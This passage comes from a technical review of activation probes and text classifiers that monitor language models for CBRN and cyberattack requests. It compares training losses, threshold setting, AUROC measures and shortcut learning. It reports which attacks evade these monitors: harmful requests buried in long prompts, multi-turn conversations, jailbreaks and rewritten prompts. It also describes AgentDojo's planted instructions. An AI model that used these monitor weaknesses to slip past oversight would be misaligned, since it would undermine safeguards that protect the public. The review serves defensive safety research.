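In a harmless exchange, the same weighting emphasizes the worst false alarm. A window with a logit of +4 has a loss of about 4.0 when the label is 0, compared with 0.13 for a window at −2, and the softmax also gives it about 400 times the weight. The weights deliberately increase only as the logit rises. If they grew with the size of the logit in either direction, they would also penalize a probe for confidently scoring the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless.

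Tokens with negative logits can together carry substantial weight in a long text, although the paper describes their weight as negligible. Each one has very little weight, but in the example they add up to about a third of the total. If the probe scored the harmless parts at −6 instead of −2, their share would fall to about 1%. In long exchanges, the correction is therefore only partial unless the probe scores harmless passages far below harmful ones.

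Two other losses, which Sharma and colleagues had proposed for their text classifiers, try to match streaming more directly. The cumulative maximum uses the highest probability so far as the prediction at each position:

$$p_t=\max_{s\le t}\sigma(\bar z_s)$$

Training on the maximum makes each prediction depend on a single position, so the probe learns from very little of the text. The annealed version starts with the ordinary probability at each position and gradually shifts to the maximum during training. The softmax-weighted loss outperformed both.

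The researchers also trained probes without smoothing, weighting, or both, and tested them in the same way as the all-layer probe. The probe with neither had the highest attack success rate. Smoothing or weighting alone lowered it, and using both lowered it most. Performance improved as the smoothing window grew to about 16 tokens and got worse with much larger windows, presumably because a long window dilutes short harmful passages just as the mean does. These comparisons seem to use the same exchanges as the headline results, so they may slightly overstate how well the chosen settings work. The researchers also cut every exchange to at most 20,000 tokens, so they did not test much longer inputs.

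### Prompts of up to a million tokens

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind researchers used long prompts to test probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and scored only prompts, so the results don't cover answers still being written. In the long attacks, the harmful request sits before, after or among whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts have a similar structure and average more than 900,000 tokens.

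The training data contained no long prompts, and only 41 of its 3,175 examples were multi-turn attacks, conversations in which the malicious purpose emerges over several turns. The researchers chose each probe's threshold on separate validation data that contained only short prompts, both ordinary requests and attacks. The results below therefore test whether a probe and its threshold work on other kinds of text. Even where the table has a "yes", the test prompts were new and of a different kind from the training prompts.

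| Test set | Kind of data used in training? | Mean (linear) | Moving average (linear) | Rolling attention (not linear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | |
| Short ordinary prompts | yes | 1.05% | 1.01% | 0.7% |
| Short security questions | yes | 11.41% | 16.78% | 6.71% |
| Multi-turn security conversations | yes | 8.20% | 75.41% | 11.48% |
| Long coding prompts | no | 0.5% | 13.55% | 1.23% |
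| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short attacks | yes | 13.69% | 11.37% | 8.58% |
| Multi-turn attacks | yes | 63.32% | 5.41% | 26.25% |
| Long attacks | no | 99.13% | 1.73% | 3.03% |
| Known jailbreaks | no | 70.48% | 2.95% | 2.41% |
| Attacks rewritten by a language model | no | 47.56% | 14.15% | 42.46% |

The mean probe misses 99% of the long attacks because averaging dilutes a short harmful request. A 100-token request in a prompt of 900,000 tokens makes up about 0.01% of the average. The moving average fixes this almost completely, but it flags three quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. A harmless discussion of hacking is likely to contain some short stretch that looks malicious, and the highest moving average depends on that stretch alone.

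When the researchers chose higher thresholds to put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms, the moving-average probe still flagged 67% of the harmless multi-turn conversations, and the share of multi-turn attacks it missed rose from 5% to 13%. The problem therefore seems to lie partly in how the probe ranks these conversations, not only in where the threshold is set.

The rolling-attention probe, which the researchers selected for further experiments partly because of its low overall error score, does more to decide which tokens matter. It first passes each activation through a small neural network with two layers of width 100, which gives a new list of numbers $y_j$. Then it takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

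$$\bar v_t=\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}e^{q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}e^{q\cdot y_j}},\qquad \text{score}=\max_t \bar v_t$$

Here $v$ measures how harmful a token looks and $q$ measures how much attention it should get. The probe has ten such pairs, called heads. It is no longer linear, because it uses a small network and because the attention weights depend on the activations.

An ordinary attention probe, which uses the same kind of weighted average over the whole prompt, missed 88% of the long attacks. For 100 relevant tokens to get half the weight in a 900,000-token prompt, each would need an attention score about 9 points higher than the rest. The probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts, although the paper says at one point that it flags too much on long texts. Adding long prompts to the training data cut its miss rate to 1.3% but raised the training cost 22-fold.

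The researchers also tried a probe called MultiMax, which keeps only the highest-scoring token for each head. It is not linear either, and neither is a more complicated design found by AlphaEvolve, Google's automated program-search system. MultiMax missed 0.4% of the long attacks and flagged 7.8% of the harmless long prompts. A version with 20 heads flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts, which shows how taking a maximum can cause false alarms on long texts.

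Some of the test sets are small. The published percentages for harmless multi-turn conversations are consistent with one probe flagging 46 of 61 and the rolling-attention probe flagging 7, so the rolling-attention probe's true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 22%. The gap between the two probes is still far too large to be chance. The rolling-attention probe also missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks.

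The comparison may also be unfair to linear probes. On a set of public classification tasks, a linear probe trained with the same code had a median AUROC of 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.94. The researchers think the gap arose because they tuned training for larger probes. They also didn't test a linear probe that reads all layers, or one trained with smoothing and softmax weights. Their results are strong evidence against averaging over a long text, but weaker evidence that a probe for long texts has to be nonlinear.

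### Requiring more than one suspicious window

He and colleagues kept the probe linear and changed the training rule again. They blame softmax weighting for many of the false alarms on sensitive terms, because it still lets a few high-scoring tokens dominate. Their method keeps the 16-token windows but computes a single loss for each exchange, based on the average of its $K$ highest-scoring windows:

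$$z_{\text{seq}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t\in\text{top }K}\bar z_t$$

They use $K=8$, so a harmful exchange needs eight suspicious windows instead of one to get a high score. A harmless exchange gets a low score only if its eight most suspicious windows all score low. Performance on Llama 3.1 8B improved when $K$ rose from 4 to 8, then fell at 16.

This requirement is weaker than it sounds because neighboring windows overlap. Eight adjacent windows cover only 23 tokens, and one stray token raises the scores of all 16 windows that contain it. In the earlier example with a token at +10, the top eight windows average −1.25, the same as the highest window. So the rule adds no protection against an isolated token beyond what the window already provides. It may help mainly by spreading each training update evenly over eight windows, whereas softmax weights can concentrate it on fewer.

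The second part of the method is a variance penalty. It gives each window a weight $p_t=\sigma(\bar z_t/2)$, which is larger for suspicious windows, and measures how widely the scores spread around their weighted mean $\mu$:

$$V=\frac{\sum_t p_t(\bar z_t-\mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t},\qquad \mu=\frac{\sum_t p_t\bar z_t}{\sum_t p_t}$$

Training adds $0.01\,V$ to the loss only for harmless exchanges, which discourages sharp peaks in harmless text. Harmful exchanges can legitimately have peaks in several places, and applying the penalty to them too generally made the probes worse. Reordering the windows leaves $V$ unchanged, so the penalty doesn't directly favor continuous stretches of evidence, although He et al. describe it that way.

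The table gives log-space AUROC, in percent, for their version of the softmax-weighted probe and for the new method with and without the penalty.

| Model and domain | Softmax-weighted loss | Top-K | Top-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, biology | 65.35 | 78.83 | 82.15 |
| Qwen3 8B, biology | 60.87 | 77.72 | 80.47 |
| Gemma 2 9B, biology | 70.53 | 82.87 | 84.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chemistry | 78.93 | 80.96 | 81.68 |
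| Qwen3 8B, chemistry | 73.45 | 75.52 | 76.22 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chemistry | 76.41 | 77.60 | 78.14 |

The paper's main claim is that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the method improves the true-positive rate "by 35.55% relative to strong streaming baselines". This is probably a gain of 35.55 percentage points rather than a relative increase, because the "16.80% increase" in log-space AUROC reported with it is the plain difference between 82.15 and 65.35 for Llama on biology. If so, the older probe caught at most about 64% of harmful exchanges at that false-positive rate. The paper gives the underlying true-positive rates only in a chart.

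Most of the biology gain comes from one of two test sets, an in-house collection of biology conversations. On Gemma, the new method beats the softmax-weighted probe by about 27 points on this set, calculated from the averages in the table. Its lead is about 1 point on the other set, which combines red-team attacks with harmless WildChat conversations. On Qwen, it leads by about 32 points on the in-house set and 7 on the other. The in-house set may well be the harder and more informative test, but outside researchers can't check its labels.

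The chemistry gains are 2 to 3 points, and the results on Llama varied by about that much between training runs. The paper's text gives chemistry gains of up to 7.9 points for the same comparison, but its results for individual datasets average to the smaller figures in the table.

He and colleagues also varied the speed of the moving average used to score new texts. On Llama, $\alpha=0.1$, the slowest of the four values they tried between 0.1 and 0.7, did best in both domains and for both the old and the new training method. Performance fell steadily as the average became faster, so an even slower average might do better. An operator who smooths logits should start near 0.1 rather than at the 0.5 that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues chose for probabilities.

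The choice of training rule mattered much less on a general collection of high-stakes conversations, which averaged about 300 tokens, a tenth the length of the CBRN exchanges. On these conversations, the new method beat the softmax-weighted probe by 0.3 to 1.1 points and trailed the best of the other probes by up to 1.4 points.

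## Setting the threshold and comparing the probe with text classifiers

Once a text has a single score, the operator flags it if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones. Because harmful exchanges are rare, the number of harmless texts flagged usually determines whether a detector is usable.

### Why small false-positive rates matter so much

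Suppose that 10 in every million exchanges are harmful. A detector with a true-positive rate (TPR) of 95% and an FPR of 0.1% flags 9.5 harmful exchanges on average and about 1,000 harmless ones, so under 1% of its flags are right. If a share $\pi$ of exchanges is harmful, the share of flags that are right, called the precision, is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

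Raising the TPR to 100% would add an average of 0.5 correct flags per million exchanges, while cutting the FPR to 0.01% would remove 900 false alarms and raise precision to about 9%. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could flag only about one in 105,000 harmless exchanges.

Whether a precision of 1% is acceptable depends on what a flag does. If a flag only stops an answer, one harmless exchange in a thousand gets interrupted, which many operators could accept. For banning accounts, 1% is far too low. Precision also changes with the share of harmful traffic, which operators rarely know, so researchers usually report the TPR and FPR instead.

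### ROC curves and AUROC

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUROC) is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still perform very poorly at the low FPRs that operators need. For example, a hypothetical detector A might score 2% of harmless texts, perhaps all those that mention toxins, above every harmful text, and the rest below every harmful text. A hypothetical detector B might score 90% of harmful texts above every harmless text, but do no better than chance at telling the other 10% from harmless texts.

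| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | 0% | 90% |
| TPR at an FPR of 5% | 100% | 90.5% |
| Log-space AUROC | 0.35 | 0.90 |

Detector A has the higher AUROC, but it catches no harmful content at FPRs below 2%. This barely affects the ordinary AUROC because FPRs below 1% cover only a hundredth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore used log-space AUROC, which spaces the FPRs logarithmically between 0.001 and 0.1. If the result is scaled so that a perfect detector gets 1, it is

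$$\text{log-space AUROC}=\frac{1}{\ln 100}\int_{0.001}^{0.1}\text{TPR}(f)\,\frac{df}{f}$$

where $f$ is the FPR. The range from 0.1% to 1% now counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. Guessing scores about 0.02 on this scale, so a value of 0.5 is much better than chance.

The researchers preferred this average to the TPR at a single FPR, which they found too noisy. With 1,000 harmless test texts, for example, an FPR of 0.1% is one false alarm. Half the score still comes from FPRs above 1%, which would be far too high on ordinary traffic. That is less of a problem in their study because their harmless test prompts included OR-Bench, which has many borderline cases, and they expected much lower FPRs in normal use.

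*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that AUROC can also be a poor guide for choosing between training methods. The probe predicted from a model's activations whether it would refuse a request. Training the probe to do well at FPRs up to 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at a threshold meant to keep the FPR below 10%, the share of refusals it caught rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and its actual FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This was an exploratory result on test data that Gao had already inspected, and a similar attempt aimed at a 5% FPR made detection much worse.

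### Two ways to choose a threshold

The simplest way to set the threshold is to fix the share of ordinary conversations that the detector may flag. *Constitutional Classifiers++* sets this share at 0.1% of WildChat conversations. With 100,000 conversations, an operator would sort their scores and put the threshold just below the 100th highest. Almost all these conversations are harmless, so the flag rate is close to the false positive rate. This method also makes detectors easy to compare, since each one flags the same number of conversations from the same set.

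But the rate can change on other traffic. The researchers set both the earlier pair of input and output classifiers and the single exchange classifier to a rate of 0.1% on WildChat. In production, the pair refused 0.073% of queries and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%. Both rates are below the target, but the pair's rate was almost twice the exchange classifier's, even though the two were set to the same rate on WildChat.

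Another method gives each kind of error a weight and picks the threshold with the lowest total. The Google DeepMind researchers behind *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* used

$$E=\frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $e_i$ is the error rate on dataset $i$. The weight $w_i$ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives, which are harmless questions that resemble attacks. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks.

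If 10 in a million prompts are attacks, one percentage point of false alarms is about 10,000 harmless prompts, and ten percentage points of missed attacks is one attack. Under these weights, one missed attack therefore counts as much as 10,000 false alarms. Cyberattack requests are probably more common than that, so each miss would count for less. For weapons that could kill thousands of people, an operator might reasonably give each miss a much higher weight.

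The validation data contained no hard negatives, so they did not influence the thresholds. The weight of 2 affects only the final test score. An operator who cares about legitimate security questions would have to include them in the data used to choose the threshold.

### Probes against fine-tuned classifiers

In principle, a text classifier can do anything a probe can. The protected model computes its activations from the text by a fixed procedure, so someone who has the full text could recompute them. Gao states this formally as $I(Y;A\mid O)=0$, which means that once the text $O$ is known, the activations $A$ carry no further information about the label $Y$. When a probe beats a classifier, the classifier must have missed some information in the text, perhaps because it was too small or had too little training.

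In the 2025 study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, the better probes ranked between text classifiers that used 2% and 9% as much compute as the protected model. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 generated attacks and 2,500 prompts from red-teamers. The red-team prompts were all ones whose answers an output classifier had flagged as harmful, so the test leaves out red-team attacks that this classifier missed. The researchers note that longer training could have improved the small classifiers.

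They also tested a method between a linear probe and a separate classifier. They copied only the last layer of the protected model, retrained the copy as a classifier, and fed it the activations from the layers below. This did about as well as a separate classifier that needs 25% extra compute, while needing an illustrative 4.25%. An operator who can spare a few percent of extra compute may therefore do better with this method than with a linear probe.

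In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the all-layer probe did better against text classifiers than the probe in the 2025 study. With every detector set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, it missed fewer harmful exchanges than the extra-small classifier and almost as few as the classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, which is about three times as large as the extra-small one. It's hard to say how much the probe had improved, because the later paper used a different measure and tested whole exchanges instead of prompts, and Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models.

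There are two reasons for caution about this result. The red-teamers had probably developed many of their attacks against text classifiers, which would make those attacks harder for the text classifiers to detect than for the probe. The researchers also report, without giving figures, that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did.

A limit on the share of WildChat conversations flagged can't prevent that. Suppose that one in 200 WildChat conversations is about biology or chemistry. A detector that flagged a fifth of these and nothing else would meet a 0.1% limit, yet a biology student would find it almost unusable. The near tie with the Haiku classifier therefore holds for ordinary users, but researchers in the life sciences could be noticeably worse off with the probe. Operators should measure the FPR on legitimate scientific questions separately, and compare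 detectors at thresholds that satisfy limits on both this rate and WildChat flags.

In Gao's refusal experiment, the probe missed fewer refusals and raised fewer false alarms than a text-based detector that used word patterns and three forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. On 762 requests not in the training data, the probe caught 71% of refusals with an FPR of 1.8%, while the text-based detector caught 62% with an FPR of 3.3%. A fully fine-tuned classifier might have done better, and the task should suit the probe because it reads the activations of the model whose refusals it predicts.

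### Probes against prompted Gemini models

Google DeepMind compared its probes for detecting cyberattack requests with three Gemini 2.5 models that were prompted but not fine-tuned for the task. The table gives the weighted test error with the current weights and with an earlier set that gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. The rolling-attention probe appears twice, first in the selected version with its usual ten-token averages, then with MultiMax scoring.

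| Detector | Missed attacks weighted 5 | Missed attacks weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 1.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.94% |
| Rolling attention, MultiMax scoring | 2.50% | 0.95% |
| Rolling attention, selected version | 2.64% | 0.88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 1.78% |
| Linear probe, mean | 6.18% | 1.63% |

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* claims that the MultiMax version "outperforms all LLMs", but with the current weights it beats only Flash Lite. The claim is still in the February 2026 revision and may be left over from an earlier draft. With the old weights, the selected version beat all three LLMs, although the MultiMax version was still marginally behind Pro. The paper's introduction more accurately describes the best probes as comparable to Flash and Pro and better than Flash Lite.

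The ranking depends on the weights partly because only the probes have an adjustable threshold. A prompted model answers yes or no, so its errors stay the same whatever the weights are. For the selected probe, the researchers chose a higher threshold when missed attacks had the lower weight. This cut false alarms on short ordinary prompts from 0.7% to 0.2% but raised the share of short attacks missed from 9% to 17%. The researchers also wrote eight more prompts for the Gemini models to see whether better instructions would help. None reduced both false alarms and missed attacks.

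A detector with a low weighted error isn't necessarily useful. Under the old weights, the linear mean probe scored better than Flash Lite because it hardly ever flagged an ordinary prompt, even though it missed every long attack and 93% of the multi-turn ones. The researchers changed the weights after seeing miss rates like these.

The published totals also don't follow from the error rates printed beside them. Applying the current weights to those rates gives about 3.1% for Flash, 4.1% for Pro and 4.2% for the selected probe. These three stay in their published order, but the MultiMax version, at about 3.6%, moves ahead of Pro. The researchers warn that the uncertainty is wide, so these small differences are weak evidence for ranking the classifiers.

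The separate error rates are more informative. These are the results for Flash and the selected probe at the current weights:

| Kind of error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Attacks rewritten by a language model missed | 20.7% | 42.5% |

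Here the probe flags fewer hard negatives than Flash, the text classifier, which is the reverse of what Anthropic found with scientific requests. One likely reason is that the probe had seen such questions in training, while Flash had only its instructions. Flash misses about half as many attacks as the probe when the request is hidden in a story or spread over several turns. It may be better at recognizing a disguised purpose because it can reason about the text.

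This comparison is weaker evidence about linear probes on CBRN content. The selected probe isn't linear, and the two linear probes had errors of 6.18% and 8.63%, though the training code was tuned for larger probes. The text classifiers in the comparison were also prompted models, and in Anthropic's earlier tests fine-tuned classifiers beat larger prompted ones. The probe clearly costs less, by a factor of more than 10,000 according to the researchers.

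### What one alarm should count

Published error rates usually treat each text as a separate case. An operator may instead handle a whole conversation or task as one case, and any flag within it triggers a review. Gao, who works at Alibaba Cloud, studied this problem with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools. If a harmless task offers $n$ independent chances for a false alarm, each with probability $p$, the chance of at least one is

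$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An event with probability $p=5\%$ has about a 40% chance of happening at least once in ten independent tries. Similarly, if a chatbot's classifier has an FPR of 0.1% per exchange and its errors are independent, about 1% of harmless ten-exchange conversations would set off an alarm. The exchanges in a conversation usually resemble one another, so the true figure could be anywhere between 0.1% and 1%. An operator can only measure it by counting alarms per conversation.

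The unit also determines how many examples the operator needs to set a threshold. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among $m$ independent harmless cases. It is too low if none of those cases comes from the top share $\alpha$ of harmless scores, which happens with probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep this probability below $\delta$, the operator needs

$$m\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

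For 95% confidence that the FPR is at most 5%, $m$ is 59 cases; for at most 0.1%, it is 2,995. Ordinary chats are plentiful, but few operators will have 3,000 independent, legitimate conversations about nerve agents. Ten exchanges from one conversation don't count as ten cases because they aren't independent.

In one of Gao's four tests, on agents using business software in a web browser, a probe for predicting task failure had an AUROC of 0.87. Only 23 independent harmless cases were available for calibration, too few to guarantee an FPR of even 10%. The procedure therefore set no threshold and raised no alarms, so its measured FPR of zero does not measure how well the probe works.

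### Whether the threshold holds on new cases

The formula for $m$ assumes that future harmless cases resemble those used for calibration. Gao tested this assumption with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads. The probe had to predict whether the agent would carry out the planted instructions. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and calibration and testing used different tasks.

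A threshold meant to keep the false alarm rate below 10% gave false alarms in 14 of 75 test cases (18.7%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a rate this high would occur less than 0.2% of the time. The text-based detector did slightly worse, at 20%, so the failure was not specific to probes.

Detection was also poor at the stricter threshold, which was meant to give an FPR of 5%. A probe that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts but caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had followed the planted instructions. Gao had decided in advance to require at least 40 such cases and therefore labels the test as having insufficient support. Missing all 38 is still a striking failure, although the AUROC and the detection rate differ partly because the AUROC was measured on single attempts and the detection rate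 on groups of ten.

None of Gao's tests involved CBRN content, and the false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% were far looser than a chatbot operator would accept. With a limit of 0.1%, the threshold depends on the rare harmless messages that score highest, so a modest change in traffic could easily multiply the number of false alarms. An operator can check for this with little effort by running the detector on new traffic without acting on its flags and comparing the flag rate with the intended one.

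## Checking whether the probe detects harm or only harmful-sounding words

A detector can fail on new traffic because it has learned something that merely accompanied harm in its training data. Researchers call this shortcut learning. For example, formatting requests misled Bricken and colleagues' classifiers. With CBRN content, the obvious shortcut is to rely on vocabulary.

Suppose a nurse asks how to treat a patient who has inhaled anthrax spores, and another user asks for help releasing anthrax spores in a crowded building. The two requests share their most distinctive words, but only the second is harmful. If the harmless training examples rarely mention anthrax, a probe can classify almost every training example correctly based on topic rather than purpose.

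A simplified model shows why training would favor this. Let the topic shift a text's activation by $s_T$ in one direction, and let a harmful purpose shift it by $s_I$ in another direction at right angles. If the probe gives these directions the weights $a$ and $c$, a text with both features gets a logit $a s_T + c s_I$ higher than a text with neither. When every training text has both features or neither, the labels can't show which of the two matters. A penalty on large weights then makes $a$ and $c$ proportional to $s_T$ and $s_I$, and the topic's share of the difference in logits is

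$$\frac{s_T^2}{s_T^2+s_I^2}$$

If the topic shifts the activation three times as far as the purpose does, this share is 90%. With harmless training texts at a logit of −4 and harmful ones at +4, the nurse's question would get $-4+0.9\times 8=3.2$, or a 96% probability of harm. Hard negatives, such as harmless texts about anthrax, are useful because they add training examples in which the topic appears without the harmful purpose.

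### Text classifiers as a control

A probe that relies on a shortcut can still score well if the test set contains the same shortcut as the training set. Researchers can check for this by training a text-only classifier on the same examples. The simplest kind is a bag-of-words classifier, which only counts words. If it scores about as well as the probe, vocabulary alone is enough to do well on the test, so the probe's score isn't evidence that it has learned anything more. A tougher control uses sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a small separate language model produces to represent the meaning of each text.

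In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones, using public datasets of each. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. A classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) reports a similar result for 15 open models. On new prompts from the training sources, every activation monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998. Embedding classifiers reached 0.98 to 0.99, and bag-of-words classifiers 0.96 to 0.98. The activation monitors' lead could matter at a very low FPR, but because bag-of-words classifiers also score so high, this test can't show whether a monitor detects harm or only harmful-sounding words.

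The high scores in *Safety Beyond the Interface* need the same caution. Its large nonlinear probe had F1 scores of 99% on WildJailbreak, 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0, three public safety datasets. In each case the training and test examples came from the same dataset, and the paper doesn't compare the probe with a simple text classifier trained on the same data. It also defines its threat as attackers who write adversarial prompts, but leaves WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts out of the test, so the 99% may mostly reflect how easy it is to tell plain harmful requests from plain harmless ones. On AEGIS 2.0, the probe beat three text classifiers with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but it had trained on examples from that dataset and the classifiers probably had not.

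A better test puts the same alarming words in both classes. XSTest, a set of 450 short prompts, pairs harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), with harmful ones about killing a person. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained linear probes on four models' activations for XSTest prompts and tested them on types of prompt left out of training. The probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, while the best text classifier, which counted short sequences of characters, reached 0.73.

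So the probes used something beyond word counts. That baseline was fairly easy to beat, though, because a character-counting classifier trained on a few hundred prompts has no information about what words mean, while a probe can draw on what the language model has learned. An embedding classifier would have been a fairer control.

### New wording and new sources

Wang and colleagues tried to remove the harm from prompts while keeping their form by having GPT-4o replace the harmful words, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o rephrased some of the harmless versions, the probes flagged at most 17% of the rephrased prompts.

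This suggests that the probes had learned how harmful datasets phrase their requests. Part of the effect may instead come from odd wording in the altered prompts. GPT-4o was told to choose similar-sounding replacements, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", which probably made some prompts unlike ordinary requests. Rephrasing could have fixed the odd wording too. The result on trigger words is simpler to interpret, with the probes flagging 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

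The probes also missed most harmful requests from datasets they hadn't been trained on, catching between 0% and 43% across seven models. The researchers kept the threshold set during training, which could explain some of these misses but not the worst ones. One probe on Gemma 3 27B flagged 10% of the ordinary requests in a new dataset but none of the harmful requests in HarmBench, and raising the threshold to flag fewer ordinary requests wouldn't have caught any of the harmful ones.

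The language models themselves did much better. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly whether requests were harmful, each model correctly classified at least 96% of the prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. The models could recognize the harm, but probes trained on at most 500 examples per class didn't learn to extract that information. The harmless examples were ordinary instructions and trivia questions, which rarely sound dangerous, so training did little to teach the probes to distinguish alarming words from harmful purposes. Probes trained on a CBRN dataset with many hard negatives should do better.

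However, training on hard negatives doesn't guarantee that a probe will work on prompts from a new source. Tsatsos trained probes on all of XSTest, including its 250 harmless prompts, most of which contain alarming words, and then tested them on OR-Bench. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of its benign but harmful-sounding prompts. They caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions from another dataset. The probes' AUROCs fell to 0.67–0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier.

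These probes were trained on only 450 prompts, and some of OR-Bench's labels may be wrong, but a false-alarm rate of about a third is far higher than mislabelling is likely to explain. Also, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench.

### Comparing the probe with the model's own refusals

A detector is most useful when the protected model fails to refuse. If a probe gets its score from the model's own decision to refuse, a jailbreak that changes the decision will also fool the probe. Mishra and colleagues describe a monitor's score for a prompt $x$ as a mixture:

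$$s(x)=a\,J(x)+b\,P(x)+\varepsilon$$

Here $J$ is a judgment of the request, based on features such as its topic and the act it asks for. $P$ rises with the probability that the model will refuse, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The researchers call a monitor faithful to the extent that $J$ dominates its score. A faithful monitor can still be inaccurate, because $J$ may be a poor judgment.

It isn't possible to read $a$ and $b$ off a score, since the judgment and the refusal both depend on the same request. The researchers therefore look at prompts that one model, A, refuses and another, B, answers, or the reverse. On these prompts, let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC with which A's monitor predicts A's refusals, and $\pi_{BA}$ the AUROC with which B's monitor predicts B's. Their test statistic is

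$$\Pi=\pi_{AB}+\pi_{BA}-1$$

Suppose both monitors give every prompt the same score, and $\pi_{AB}$ is 0.7. Model A refused exactly the prompts that model B answered, so $\pi_{BA}$ is 0.3 and $\Pi$ is 0. A positive $\Pi$ means the monitors' scores tend to track their own models' refusals. The test can't detect a tendency to refuse that all the models share.

Much of the study concerns Latent Guard, a monitor from earlier research. It compares a prompt's activation with the average activations of harmful and harmless prompts, and averages the difference in similarity over all layers. The researchers read it at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the model's reply. On reworded prompts, $\Pi$ was 0.05 at the first position and 0.42 at the second. The model's probability of opening its reply with typical refusal words had a $\Pi$ of 0.49. The monitor is therefore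 close to faithful at the end of the request, but just before the reply it largely tracks the refusal.

The 2,248 reworded prompts include harmful requests written in slang, with misspellings, inside jailbreaks or with a persuasive justification. The harmless prompts include ordinary requests placed inside jailbreaks and requests that sound violent, such as one for a plan to "assassinate procrastination". The median model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, the researchers set every monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. The table gives medians over the 15 models.

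| Detector | Training examples per class | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | – | – | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, end of request | 100 | 0.62 | 22.5% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 100 | 0.78 | 43.9% |
| Linear probe, end of request | 2,000 | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Bag of words | 2,000 | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence embeddings, linear classifier | 2,000 | 0.79 | 32.7% |
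| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier | none from this study | 0.81 | 39.5% |

At the end of the request, Latent Guard caught fewer harmful prompts than the refusals did in 13 models, and it didn't catch more in any model. Training it on 2,000 examples per class raised its AUROC only to 0.65, below the bag-of-words classifier's. The linear probe did much better, but overall it performed only about as well as the embedding classifier.

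The linear probe's AUROC on harmful requests with a persuasive justification was 0.11 higher than the embedding classifier's, and the probe was ahead in all 15 models. This is the study's best evidence that activations help detect harmful requests whose purpose is disguised, although the advantage appeared only with 2,000 examples per class.

The probe also seemed to handle harmless requests that sound violent unusually well. When the researchers set thresholds on these requests alone, it caught 47 percentage points more harmful prompts than the refusals did, while a nonlinear embedding classifier gained only 3. At that threshold, however, the probe flagged 59% of the harmless prompts wrapped in a jailbreak, because it responded to the wrapping itself.

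Latent Guard caught the most harmful content when the researchers applied it to activations just before the reply, but at that position it mainly predicts whether the model will refuse. A linear probe trained there on 100 examples per class caught 8 percentage points more harmful content than the model's own refusals did, while one trained on 2,000 per class caught 2.5 points less. The researchers argue that the extra harm labels pull the probe away from the refusal signal that had made it effective.

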